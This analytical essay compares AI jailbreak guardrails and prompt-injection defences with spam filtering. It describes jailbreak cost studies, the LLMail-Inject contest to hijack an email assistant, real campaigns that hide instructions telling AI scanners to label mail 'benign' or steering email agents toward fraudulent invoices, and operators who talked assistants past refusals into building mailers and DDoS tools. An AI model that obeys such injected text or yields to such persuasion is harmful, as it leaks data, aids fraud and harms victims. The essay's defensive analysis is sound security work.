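| GPT-5.6 Sol | 0 | 0 | more than $14,000, if one exists |

The $14,000 figure comes from *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (2026), which also puts the cost of finding a universal jailbreak of Grok 4.5 for cyberattacks at $24. More than three-quarters of the expert's attacks worked on Grok 4.5, so experience helped far more than a bigger budget for random attempts would have.

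The zeros are encouraging, but the team may have missed many jailbreaks. If none of 1,000 random attacks works, the true success rate could still be as high as about 3 in 1,000, at 95% confidence. The building blocks allow more than 100 million combinations, so roughly 300,000 of them could work. Compared with human reviewers, the automated judges also missed about 24% of successful jailbreaks, although they rarely counted a failure as a success. The human reviewers weren't specialists in the weapons concerned, so the study doesn't establish how many of the harmful answers were correct.

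The biggest limitation is that Timm and colleagues tested only attacks that were fixed in advance. They left out methods that adapt to a model's responses, including Boundary Point Jailbreaking, which beat earlier classifiers for a few hundred dollars, though from accounts exempt from bans. The $14,000 is therefore a minimum for one way of searching, and a different method might be much cheaper. The results are from July 2026 and don't cover later models such as Claude Fable 5.2 and GPT-6 Astra.

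Skilled people who can adapt have done better. Davies reported that the UK institute's team had broken every model it had tested. One model took about 10 minutes, using an attack that was already public, but another released six months later took more than seven hours. GPT-5 was recent at the time of the talk, so these figures are too old to describe the models of late 2026. They still show how quickly determined developers can make a model harder to break.

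Davies attributed the improvement mainly to companies' investment in safeguards, because more capable models were only slightly harder to break. The same model could take about five hours to jailbreak for biological misuse and 10 minutes for other kinds of harm. In FAR.AI's tests, the expert found 10 universal jailbreaks for biology on Grok 4.3 and none on Grok 4.5, but the newer model was no better in any other area.

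A spammer whose costs rose fortyfold would almost certainly go out of business, but seven hours is less than a day's work for someone with a serious plan to attack a power grid. Longer times do deter casual users and give the developer more opportunity to notice the attempts. Davies expected attackers to keep improving too, and thought developers were a long way from solving the problem.

### Taking the request elsewhere

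Spammers also looked for weak defences. When Kanich and colleagues had Storm send its pharmacy adverts to test accounts, only about one in 15,000 reached a Gmail inbox and none reached a Hotmail inbox. But many smaller mail domains seemed to have no effective protection, and much of Storm's income may have come from their users.

That didn't make Gmail's filter any less useful to Gmail's users, because a spammer had to get past it to reach them, however bad the filters were elsewhere. A guardrail, by contrast, mostly protects people who aren't using the model. If one company's model refuses to help with an attack but another's agrees, the refusal doesn't protect the victim.

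A jailbreaker's cost is therefore the cost of breaking whichever capable model is cheapest to break. If all four models in FAR.AI's test can do the job, that cost is $58, and it would still be $58 if Anthropic made Fable 5 ten times harder to break. If only Fable 5 or GPT-5.6 Sol can do it, the same kind of search costs more than $14,000. So strong safeguards matter most for tasks that only the strongest models can do, which is also why capability gain comes first on Anthropic's scale.

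Some direct evidence shows that attackers switch models. In the prompt logs that Cisco Talos analysed, one attacker gave up on a censored model and moved to an uncensored version, which complied. People with legitimate reasons switch too. Timm and colleagues needed AI models to rate the harmfulness of their test requests, and they used openly available ones because commercial models often refused. Hugging Face's staff did the same when guardrails blocked their investigation of a break-in.

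These cases don't show how often people switch to another model after a refusal. Some probably give up, and others may settle for a model that isn't good enough for what they planned. A refusal may also delay an attacker long enough for someone to notice.

FAR.AI proposes a minimum standard for every leading model, based on defences that other companies already use. It suggests governments could require this of the models they buy. By FAR.AI's figures, bringing Grok 4.5 up to the level of Gemini 3.1 Pro would raise the lowest price from $58 to $278. Improving Fable 5 could not raise it. The standard would do much less about models that anyone can download, because users can remove their guardrails altogether. Davies said developers had made far less progress on protecting those models.

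### Is everyday misuse more like spam?

Most people who misuse AI aren't trying to build weapons. Many probably want to make money through fraud, which often works like spam, with many attempts and a small profit on each. If so, the economics of spam should apply to them, and a guardrail that stops most attempts could make their fraud unprofitable.

The bulk email operation that Cisco Talos found, which sent fake "account update" messages, fits this description well. The system rotated five subject lines and put a tracking image in every message to see which ones people opened, much as Graham-Cumming did in his 2004 experiment. The operator knew a lot about email but little about programming, and left almost all the technical work to an AI assistant.

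This lowers F, the fixed costs in the formula for a spammer's profit. Kanich and colleagues guessed that running Storm's software took the work of two or three good programmers, and thought that spam was profitable only for groups that could do everything themselves. An AI assistant that replaces some of those programmers could make much smaller operations profitable. It might also raise c, the chance of a sale, by writing more persuasive messages, though the logs don't show whether it did.

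A spam filter checks every copy of a message, so missing one copy lets only that copy through. But a guardrail often checks the conversation in which an assistant builds the system that sends the messages, and a single miss there can lead to millions of emails that the guardrail never checks. The comparison with spam works better for a scam in which an AI model writes to each victim individually, because the guardrail can then check every exchange.

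Tools also need repairs, which give a guardrail more chances to block the attacker. Another person in the Talos logs, who seemed to control nearly 2,000 hijacked Android TVs, used AI to build software for flooding websites with traffic. The model objected only after it had written the basic tool, but after that the operator had to keep persuading it to fix faults. The refusals came too late to stop the tool from being built, but they made it harder to maintain.

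Developers put less effort into stopping fraud than into stopping the most dangerous requests. Anthropic's cyberattack classifiers for Fable 5 cover fraud and scams only when those involve malware or some other cyber element. Anthropic has separate classifiers for some of the topics these exclude, but doesn't say whether fraud is one of them.

This may be a reasonable choice, because a fraudster still has to reach the victims and collect their money. In the bulk email case, the messages lacked a valid digital signature identifying the sender, and Gmail began limiting how many it would accept. Banks can also stop some of the payments. A developer can therefore tolerate more misses on fraud than on weapons, provided that mail providers and banks maintain their own defences.

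## Prompt injection and defences that do not read the content

Mail providers now filter out prompt injections as well as spam. In 2026, Microsoft updated Defender for Office 365, its email security product, to stop messages containing instructions for AI assistants before they reach a mailbox. *Microsoft Defender for Office 365 Blocks Prompt Injections* (Office 365 for IT Pros, 2026) explains that attackers can hide these instructions in text the recipient doesn't see. Microsoft's search system still indexes the hidden text, and its Copilot assistant may read it when answering the recipient's questions.

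Prompt injection resembles spam more than jailbreaking does, partly because a stranger attacks the user and partly because the attacker can't switch to an easier model. An attacker who wants access to a particular person's inbox has to fool the assistant that person uses, so a better defence protects its users even if other assistants are easier to fool. Attackers can still send the same message to everyone and profit from the users with the weakest protection.

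### Why a miss costs more

A person can ignore a spam message, but an AI agent may act on what it reads. *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (2026) describes a contest designed with the UK AI Security Institute and several AI companies. The paper gives the example of an email-sorting agent that follows a hidden instruction to mark a message about a contract deadline as read, so the user misses the deadline.

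Suppose an attacker sends a million emails and a filter catches 99% of them, which leaves 10,000. In the earlier pharmacy example, 10,000 delivered adverts led to only 0.08 sales. AI models follow injected instructions far more often than people buy advertised pills. *Indirect Prompt Injection in the Wild* (Khodayari, Acharya and Zhang, 2026) tested 13 models on web pages containing injections. The models complied in up to 8% of tests when they received a page as plain text, and in 0.2% to 1.1% when they received more of its structure. If 10,000 assistants each read one of the emails and 0.2% complied, the attacker would succeed 20 times. This is only an illustration, since a model that follows a prank instruction on a web page might still refuse to send money.

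Willison calls a filter that catches 99% of attacks "effectively worthless", since a single successful attack can leak private data. That judgment is too strong for an assistant that can only write summaries, but about right for one that can read confidential files and email strangers.

### A contest to hijack an email assistant

*LLMail-Inject* (Abdelnabi, Fay and colleagues, 2025) describes a public contest in which 839 people made 461,640 attempts to take over a simulated email assistant. The contest ran in two phases between December 2024 and April 2025.

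Each participant wrote an email to a simulated user, who then asked the assistant to summarise recent mail or answer a question about it. To succeed, the email had to be among those the assistant read, get past the defence, and make the assistant send a particular message to a particular address. At one level, the assistant's message also had to contain a profit forecast from someone else's email.

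Participants couldn't see the assistant's replies, but they knew which defence they faced, learned which steps each attempt had completed, and weren't penalised for failing. A real attacker would usually get less feedback.

The organisers tried four defences, separately and together. The first was Prompt Shield, a commercial Microsoft classifier that judges the text of an email. The second, TaskTracker, applies a linear probe to the change in a model's activations when it reads the email, to detect whether the email has diverted the model from its task. The third was a language model used as a judge. The fourth, spotlighting, marks the text of the emails so that the assistant can tell it apart from the user's instructions, but doesn't detect attacks.

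| Defence | Teams that managed to steal the forecast from a GPT-4o-mini assistant | Average attempts before a team's first success, all levels |
|---|---|---|
| Text classifier | 60.0% | 89 |
| Spotlighting | 52.9% | not given |
| TaskTracker | 44.0% | 159 |
| Language-model judge | 31.8% | 506 |
| All combined | 16.6% | not given |

The averages in the last column cover only teams that eventually succeeded, and vary enormously from team to team. Fewer than 1% of all attempts in the first phase worked, so the assistant looks much safer when measured by attempts than by determined teams.

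Disguising the attacks also seems to have made them less effective, as Paul Graham predicted would happen to spammers who toned down their adverts. In the first phase, about 19% of the emails that the defences flagged had got the assistant to send a message, compared with 4% of those that went undetected. However, some of the undetected emails were probably weak attempts that no defence had reason to flag, so the effect of disguise may be smaller than this difference.

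After the contest, the organisers ran the detectors on every first-phase email that had made an assistant send a message. The judge caught 99.4% of them and the text classifier 60.4%. Yet nearly a third of the teams that had faced the judge at the forecast level got past it. Detectors usually do worse against attackers who can adapt than on a fixed set of attacks. The detectors raised no false alarms on a set of harmless synthetic emails. If that set was the 300 emails used to calibrate them, the true false-alarm rate could still be as high as 1%, or one lost message every two days for someone who receives 50 a day.

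The text classifier did badly because ordinary email is full of instructions. One successful entry read like a friendly note from a colleague asking for a confirmation that someone had forgotten to send. A spam filter can learn to treat adverts for cheap mortgages as suspicious because most legitimate messages don't contain them, but a filter that treated requests the same way would block much of what people use email for.

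For the second phase, the organisers strengthened the defences and blocked close copies of earlier attacks. Nobody beat the full combination of defences on GPT-4o-mini. The organisers had changed many things at once, so they couldn't tell which changes helped most. This phase also had only a quarter as many attempts as the first.

The models in the contest are now old. When Abdelnabi and colleagues replayed the attacks on GPT-5 at its high-reasoning setting, 22.8% worked, although at most 0.2% of the attacks in earlier tests of agents had worked on it. They later had GPT-5.4 write 500 new attacks based on the techniques that had succeeded. These worked 18% of the time on GPT-5.4-mini and 2% of the time on GPT-5.2. Nobody refined the new attacks after a failure, so a persistent attacker would probably do better.

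### What attackers send in practice

Real injections are still rare in email compared with phishing, fraudulent mail that tries to steal passwords or money. Touil (2026) reports that Microsoft Defender caught almost 10,000 injection attempts by email in four weeks, or around 350 a day. A single phishing campaign earlier in the year reached 2.37 million messages in one day (Microsoft, 2026). Defender can count only the injections it recognises, but it would have to miss nearly all of them for the true numbers to be similar.

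Many injections target the AI that filters the mail rather than the one that summarises it. Scholten and Filar (2026) write in *Adversarial prompt injection payload for evading AI-based detection* that almost all the injections their company, Sublime Security, had been seeing were attempts to get a harmless verdict from AI security tools. In an early example from September 2025, a fake Booking.com invoice contained hidden text telling any language model that read it to classify the message as "benign", according to SC Media's *Malicious email with prompt injection targets AI-based scanners*. Spammers could add good words to a message to influence an older filter such as naive Bayes, but they couldn't instruct it to return a particular verdict.

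The good-word attack has also come back in its original form. OECD's *Over One Million Phishing Emails Evade AI Security via Text Salting* (2026) describes phishing emails padded with hidden innocent text to get them past both traditional and AI filters. In a case from Sublime Security, the attacker copied the text of a newsletter that filters were letting through. Sublime's system still caught the email from other signs, such as suspicious links and a first-time sender. A researcher who had seen a few dozen cases of hidden padding in one week told IT Brew that they "did not see it work".

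Attackers have targeted email assistants. *Prompt Injection Goes After the Inbox* (Trent, 2026) describes an October 2026 campaign that sent financial controllers fake invoices for around $88,000. The messages impersonated the heads of the recipients' companies and used an expiring discount to press for quick payment, as invoice fraud often does. They also contained invisible instructions for any AI agent that read the mail.

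On the web, injections are even rarer, and many aren't criminal. Khodayari and colleagues searched 1.2 billion web addresses from an October 2025 archive and confirmed injections on 9,676 pages, or about one page in 124,000. With additional searches of internet-connected servers, they found 15,387 injections in total, 95% of which came from 54 templates. Site operators had placed most of the injections in the archive themselves. Common aims were to stop AI systems from using a site's content or to identify bots, though about 1,500 injections were meant to improve someone's reputation.

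The search looked for known phrases, so it would have missed injections that used other wording. Only 43% of its matches in the archive were real injections, and the rest included harmless pages such as tutorials and news articles about injection.

Google found the same problem in its own scan of the web, where most of the suspicious text came from people writing about injection. The real cases included pranks, attempts to get AI assistants to promote a business, and a small number of crude attempts to steal data or delete files. The malicious category grew by 32% between November 2025 and February 2026, but Google didn't publish the number of cases. It expects attacks to become more common and more sophisticated as agents become more capable.

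Microsoft found many attempts to plant lasting recommendations in assistants' memories, using links that open the assistant with a prompt already filled in. Marketers may use such links instead of waiting for an assistant to visit their pages. This is probably the closest thing yet to ordinary commercial spam for AI.

### Why detection isn't expected to solve the problem

The best-known argument against relying on detection is *Prompt injection is not SQL injection*, by David C of the UK's National Cyber Security Centre. It compares prompt injection with SQL injection, an older attack in which text typed into a web form runs as a database command. Programmers can prevent SQL injection completely by passing commands and data to the database separately. A language model has no such separation, because it predicts what comes next from a single stream of text. David C therefore thinks prompt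 injection may never be fully preventable, and advises buyers to beware of any product that claims to "stop" it.

Google and OpenAI have said similar things. Gavish writes that injection isn't the kind of problem "you 'solve' and move on". OpenAI has called it "unlikely to ever be fully 'solved'", in a post quoted in Felker's *I Built a Prompt Injection Guard in 48 Hours*. Felker's detector scored about 0.97 out of 1 on his tests, on a measure that combines missed attacks and false alarms, but it then failed on a single sentence in Spanish.

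Felker concludes that detecting injections is a game nobody can win, and says spam filters have been losing the same game for decades. That is unfair to spam filters, because although they never stopped all spam, the best ones let through so little that most users could ignore it. Even a few misses would be much more serious for an agent with access to a bank account.

*AI Agents May Always Fall for Prompt Injections* (Abdelnabi and Bagdasarian, 2026) argues more generally that an attacker can always invent a context in which a forbidden action looks legitimate, while a defender who tightens the rules will block requests that really are legitimate. Jailbreak classifiers face the same dilemma when a user claims to have permission. The argument is strongest against defences that judge only what the attacker has written, and weaker against those that can check something the attacker can't change,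 such as a company's own record of its suppliers' bank accounts.

### Spam checks that ignore the words

A lot of spam control works without reading the message. Sender reputation scores a server or domain on its past mail, so a provider can reject a known spammer's next message regardless of its content. Rate limits cap how much mail a provider accepts from one sender in a given time, which hurts a business that depends on millions of deliveries.

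Both work better if the provider knows who really sent a message, and email originally let anyone put any address in the "From" line. Three standards now make this harder:

- **SPF (Sender Policy Framework):** The owner of a domain publishes a list of servers that may send its mail, and the receiving server checks whether the sender is on it.
- **DKIM (DomainKeys Identified Mail):** The sender attaches a cryptographic signature, which the receiving server checks with a key that the signing domain publishes.
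- **DMARC (Domain-based Message Authentication, Reporting and Conformance):** At least one of the other two checks must pass for the domain shown in the "From" line. The domain's owner can ask receivers to quarantine or reject mail that fails.

The AI-built bulk mailer in the Cisco Talos logs failed one of these checks. The operator had persuaded the AI assistant with a story about the addresses, but Gmail checked the signatures, which the story couldn't change. Google's dashboard for bulk senders showed a DKIM pass rate of 0.0% day after day, and Gmail eventually began limiting the mail, citing the failed signatures. The signatures stayed broken throughout the recorded sessions.

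Gmail's check caught a technical mistake, though, not the deception. An operator who controls a domain can sign its mail correctly, and DKIM will then pass however misleading the message is. But valid signatures would have linked all the mail to that domain, so complaints could have damaged its reputation.

In a large phishing campaign that Microsoft tracked, the attackers split words such as "funding" with invisible characters, much as spammers had once broken up "Viagra" with HTML comments. The characters were well known from research on prompt injection, and Microsoft found the campaign while looking for injections, but the messages it examined contained no instructions for AI.

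Other layers of Defender, which didn't depend on spotting the invisible characters, flagged over 99% of the messages. These layers included classifiers that read the text as well as checks on sender reputation and authentication, so the figure doesn't show how well the sender checks would have done alone. Judging the sender was harder than usual because the attackers used ActiveCampaign, a legitimate marketing platform with a good reputation.

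### Checking who the user is

AI companies can check identity too. Anthropic's Life Sciences Verification Program gives professionals in the field access to several Claude models with safeguards that are more permissive for biology. In cybersecurity, the trusted access programme that OpenAI opened to Hugging Face after its break-in serves a similar purpose.

Evidence about who the user is helps with claims of permission, which a classifier can't check from the prompt alone. Anthropic says that sophisticated attackers know how to disguise dangerous biology as ordinary research. Evidence that the user works at a real laboratory makes that disguise harder, although it doesn't show what the user will do with the answer.

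Verifying users does little against prompt injection, because the attacker isn't the user. A verified researcher's agent can still read a stranger's email that contains a hidden instruction. It might even be a better target, since its safeguards would be more permissive than those of an ordinary user's agent.

### Marking where text came from

Defending against injection requires information about who wrote each piece of text the model reads. Spotlighting is meant to give the model this information by marking outside text, and David C agrees that such marking makes attacks harder. But in the LLMail-Inject contest, more than half of the teams that faced spotlighting alone at the forecast level beat it.

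The comparison with email authentication is weak here. A mail server can reject an unsigned message using ordinary code, and nothing in the message can change the result. A mark on a piece of text only influences how the model treats it, and the model may still follow instructions in the text.

A model that never followed instructions from outside sources could still be misled by false information from them. In *Agent Data Injection Attacks are Realistic Threats to AI Agents* (2026), Choi, Kim and colleagues got agents to take unintended actions by feeding them false data instead of commands. They found serious vulnerabilities of this kind in several widely used products, including Claude Code, Codex and Gemini CLI, and concluded that current agents don't keep trusted and untrusted data separate.

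### Limiting what an agent can do

The most promising defence is to assume that some injections will succeed and limit the damage. David C recommends safeguards in ordinary code that constrain an agent's actions, and likes a simple rule from an online discussion between Simon Willison and Baibhav Bista: when a model processes text from someone, its privileges should drop to that person's level.

Under this rule, a company's assistant can't read the company's files or send messages in its name while processing a stranger's email, because the stranger can't do those things either. Every successful attack in LLMail-Inject made the assistant send a message, so the rule would have stopped them all without having to detect any.

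The assistant could still write a misleading summary. Mascellino (2026), in *Attackers Hide AI Prompt Injections Inside Phishing Emails*, reports on a campaign found by the security company Barracuda that tried to exploit this. Each email had a password-protected attachment for the human to open and hidden text that could make an assistant describe the message as legitimate or urgent. Like a spammer's subject line, the injection is meant to persuade a person to open something, and the person can still decide not to.

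Developers can preserve more of an agent's usefulness by dividing the work between two models. One reads the email but can only fill in fixed fields, such as a date and an amount. The other can take actions but sees only those fields, so a hidden command never reaches it. A false amount or account number could still get through, so it also helps to restrict the actions themselves. In Uchibeke's contest, false claims of authority almost never worked on the payment agent when its instructions listed exactly who could receive money. Enforcing that list in ordinary code would be stronger, because the restriction would no longer depend on the model following its instructions.

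Rate limits carry over less well. A cap on outgoing messages would stop a hijacked agent from spamming thousands of people, but an attacker who wants one password needs only one email. Monitoring may be more useful. David C suggests logging an agent's failed tool calls, since attackers usually have to refine an injection before it works. The teams in LLMail-Inject often needed dozens or hundreds of attempts, which would give defenders many failures to notice, unless the attacker practised on a private account first.

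### Trusted sources can carry bad instructions

A valid signature proves which domain takes responsibility for a message, but it doesn't prove that the message is safe to obey. The email in Barracuda's sample came from a public-sector domain, which helped it pass filters based on reputation. If an attacker hijacks a colleague's account, mail from that account will normally pass SPF, DKIM and DMARC because it comes from the colleague's real mail server.

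People who trust a sender may also switch off other checks. Microsoft's *Email threat landscape* (2026) warns that malicious messages imitating familiar business services have exposed the risks of security overrides, settings that let chosen mail bypass the filter. An agent that obeyed every message from an approved list of senders would have the same weakness.

The problem is worse on the web, where many people can write on one page. A secure connection proves which site a page came from, but not who wrote each comment on it. In the web archive that Khodayari and colleagues searched, about 19% of the injections were in text that outsiders had contributed to a site, mostly in material like job adverts. Reputation works against spammers because they have to send a lot of mail, which gives each domain a record. A planted comment has no record of its own and benefits from the reputation of the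 site it appears on.

Permission limits can handle pages with several authors if the system trusts each page only as much as its least trustworthy author. But then almost the whole web is untrusted, and an agent that reads a single page can no longer send a message or buy anything based on it. People want agents because they can do those things. For example, someone who asks an assistant to pay the invoices in their inbox is asking it to act on text written by outsiders.

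Barracuda recommends that a person approve all payments and any changes to a supplier's details. Anthropic's experiment with Claude Code showed that people often approve routine requests without looking, so if an assistant asked about every invoice, the user might soon stop checking them. An assistant that asked only when money was going to a new account would interrupt much less often, and the user could phone the supplier to check the account number.
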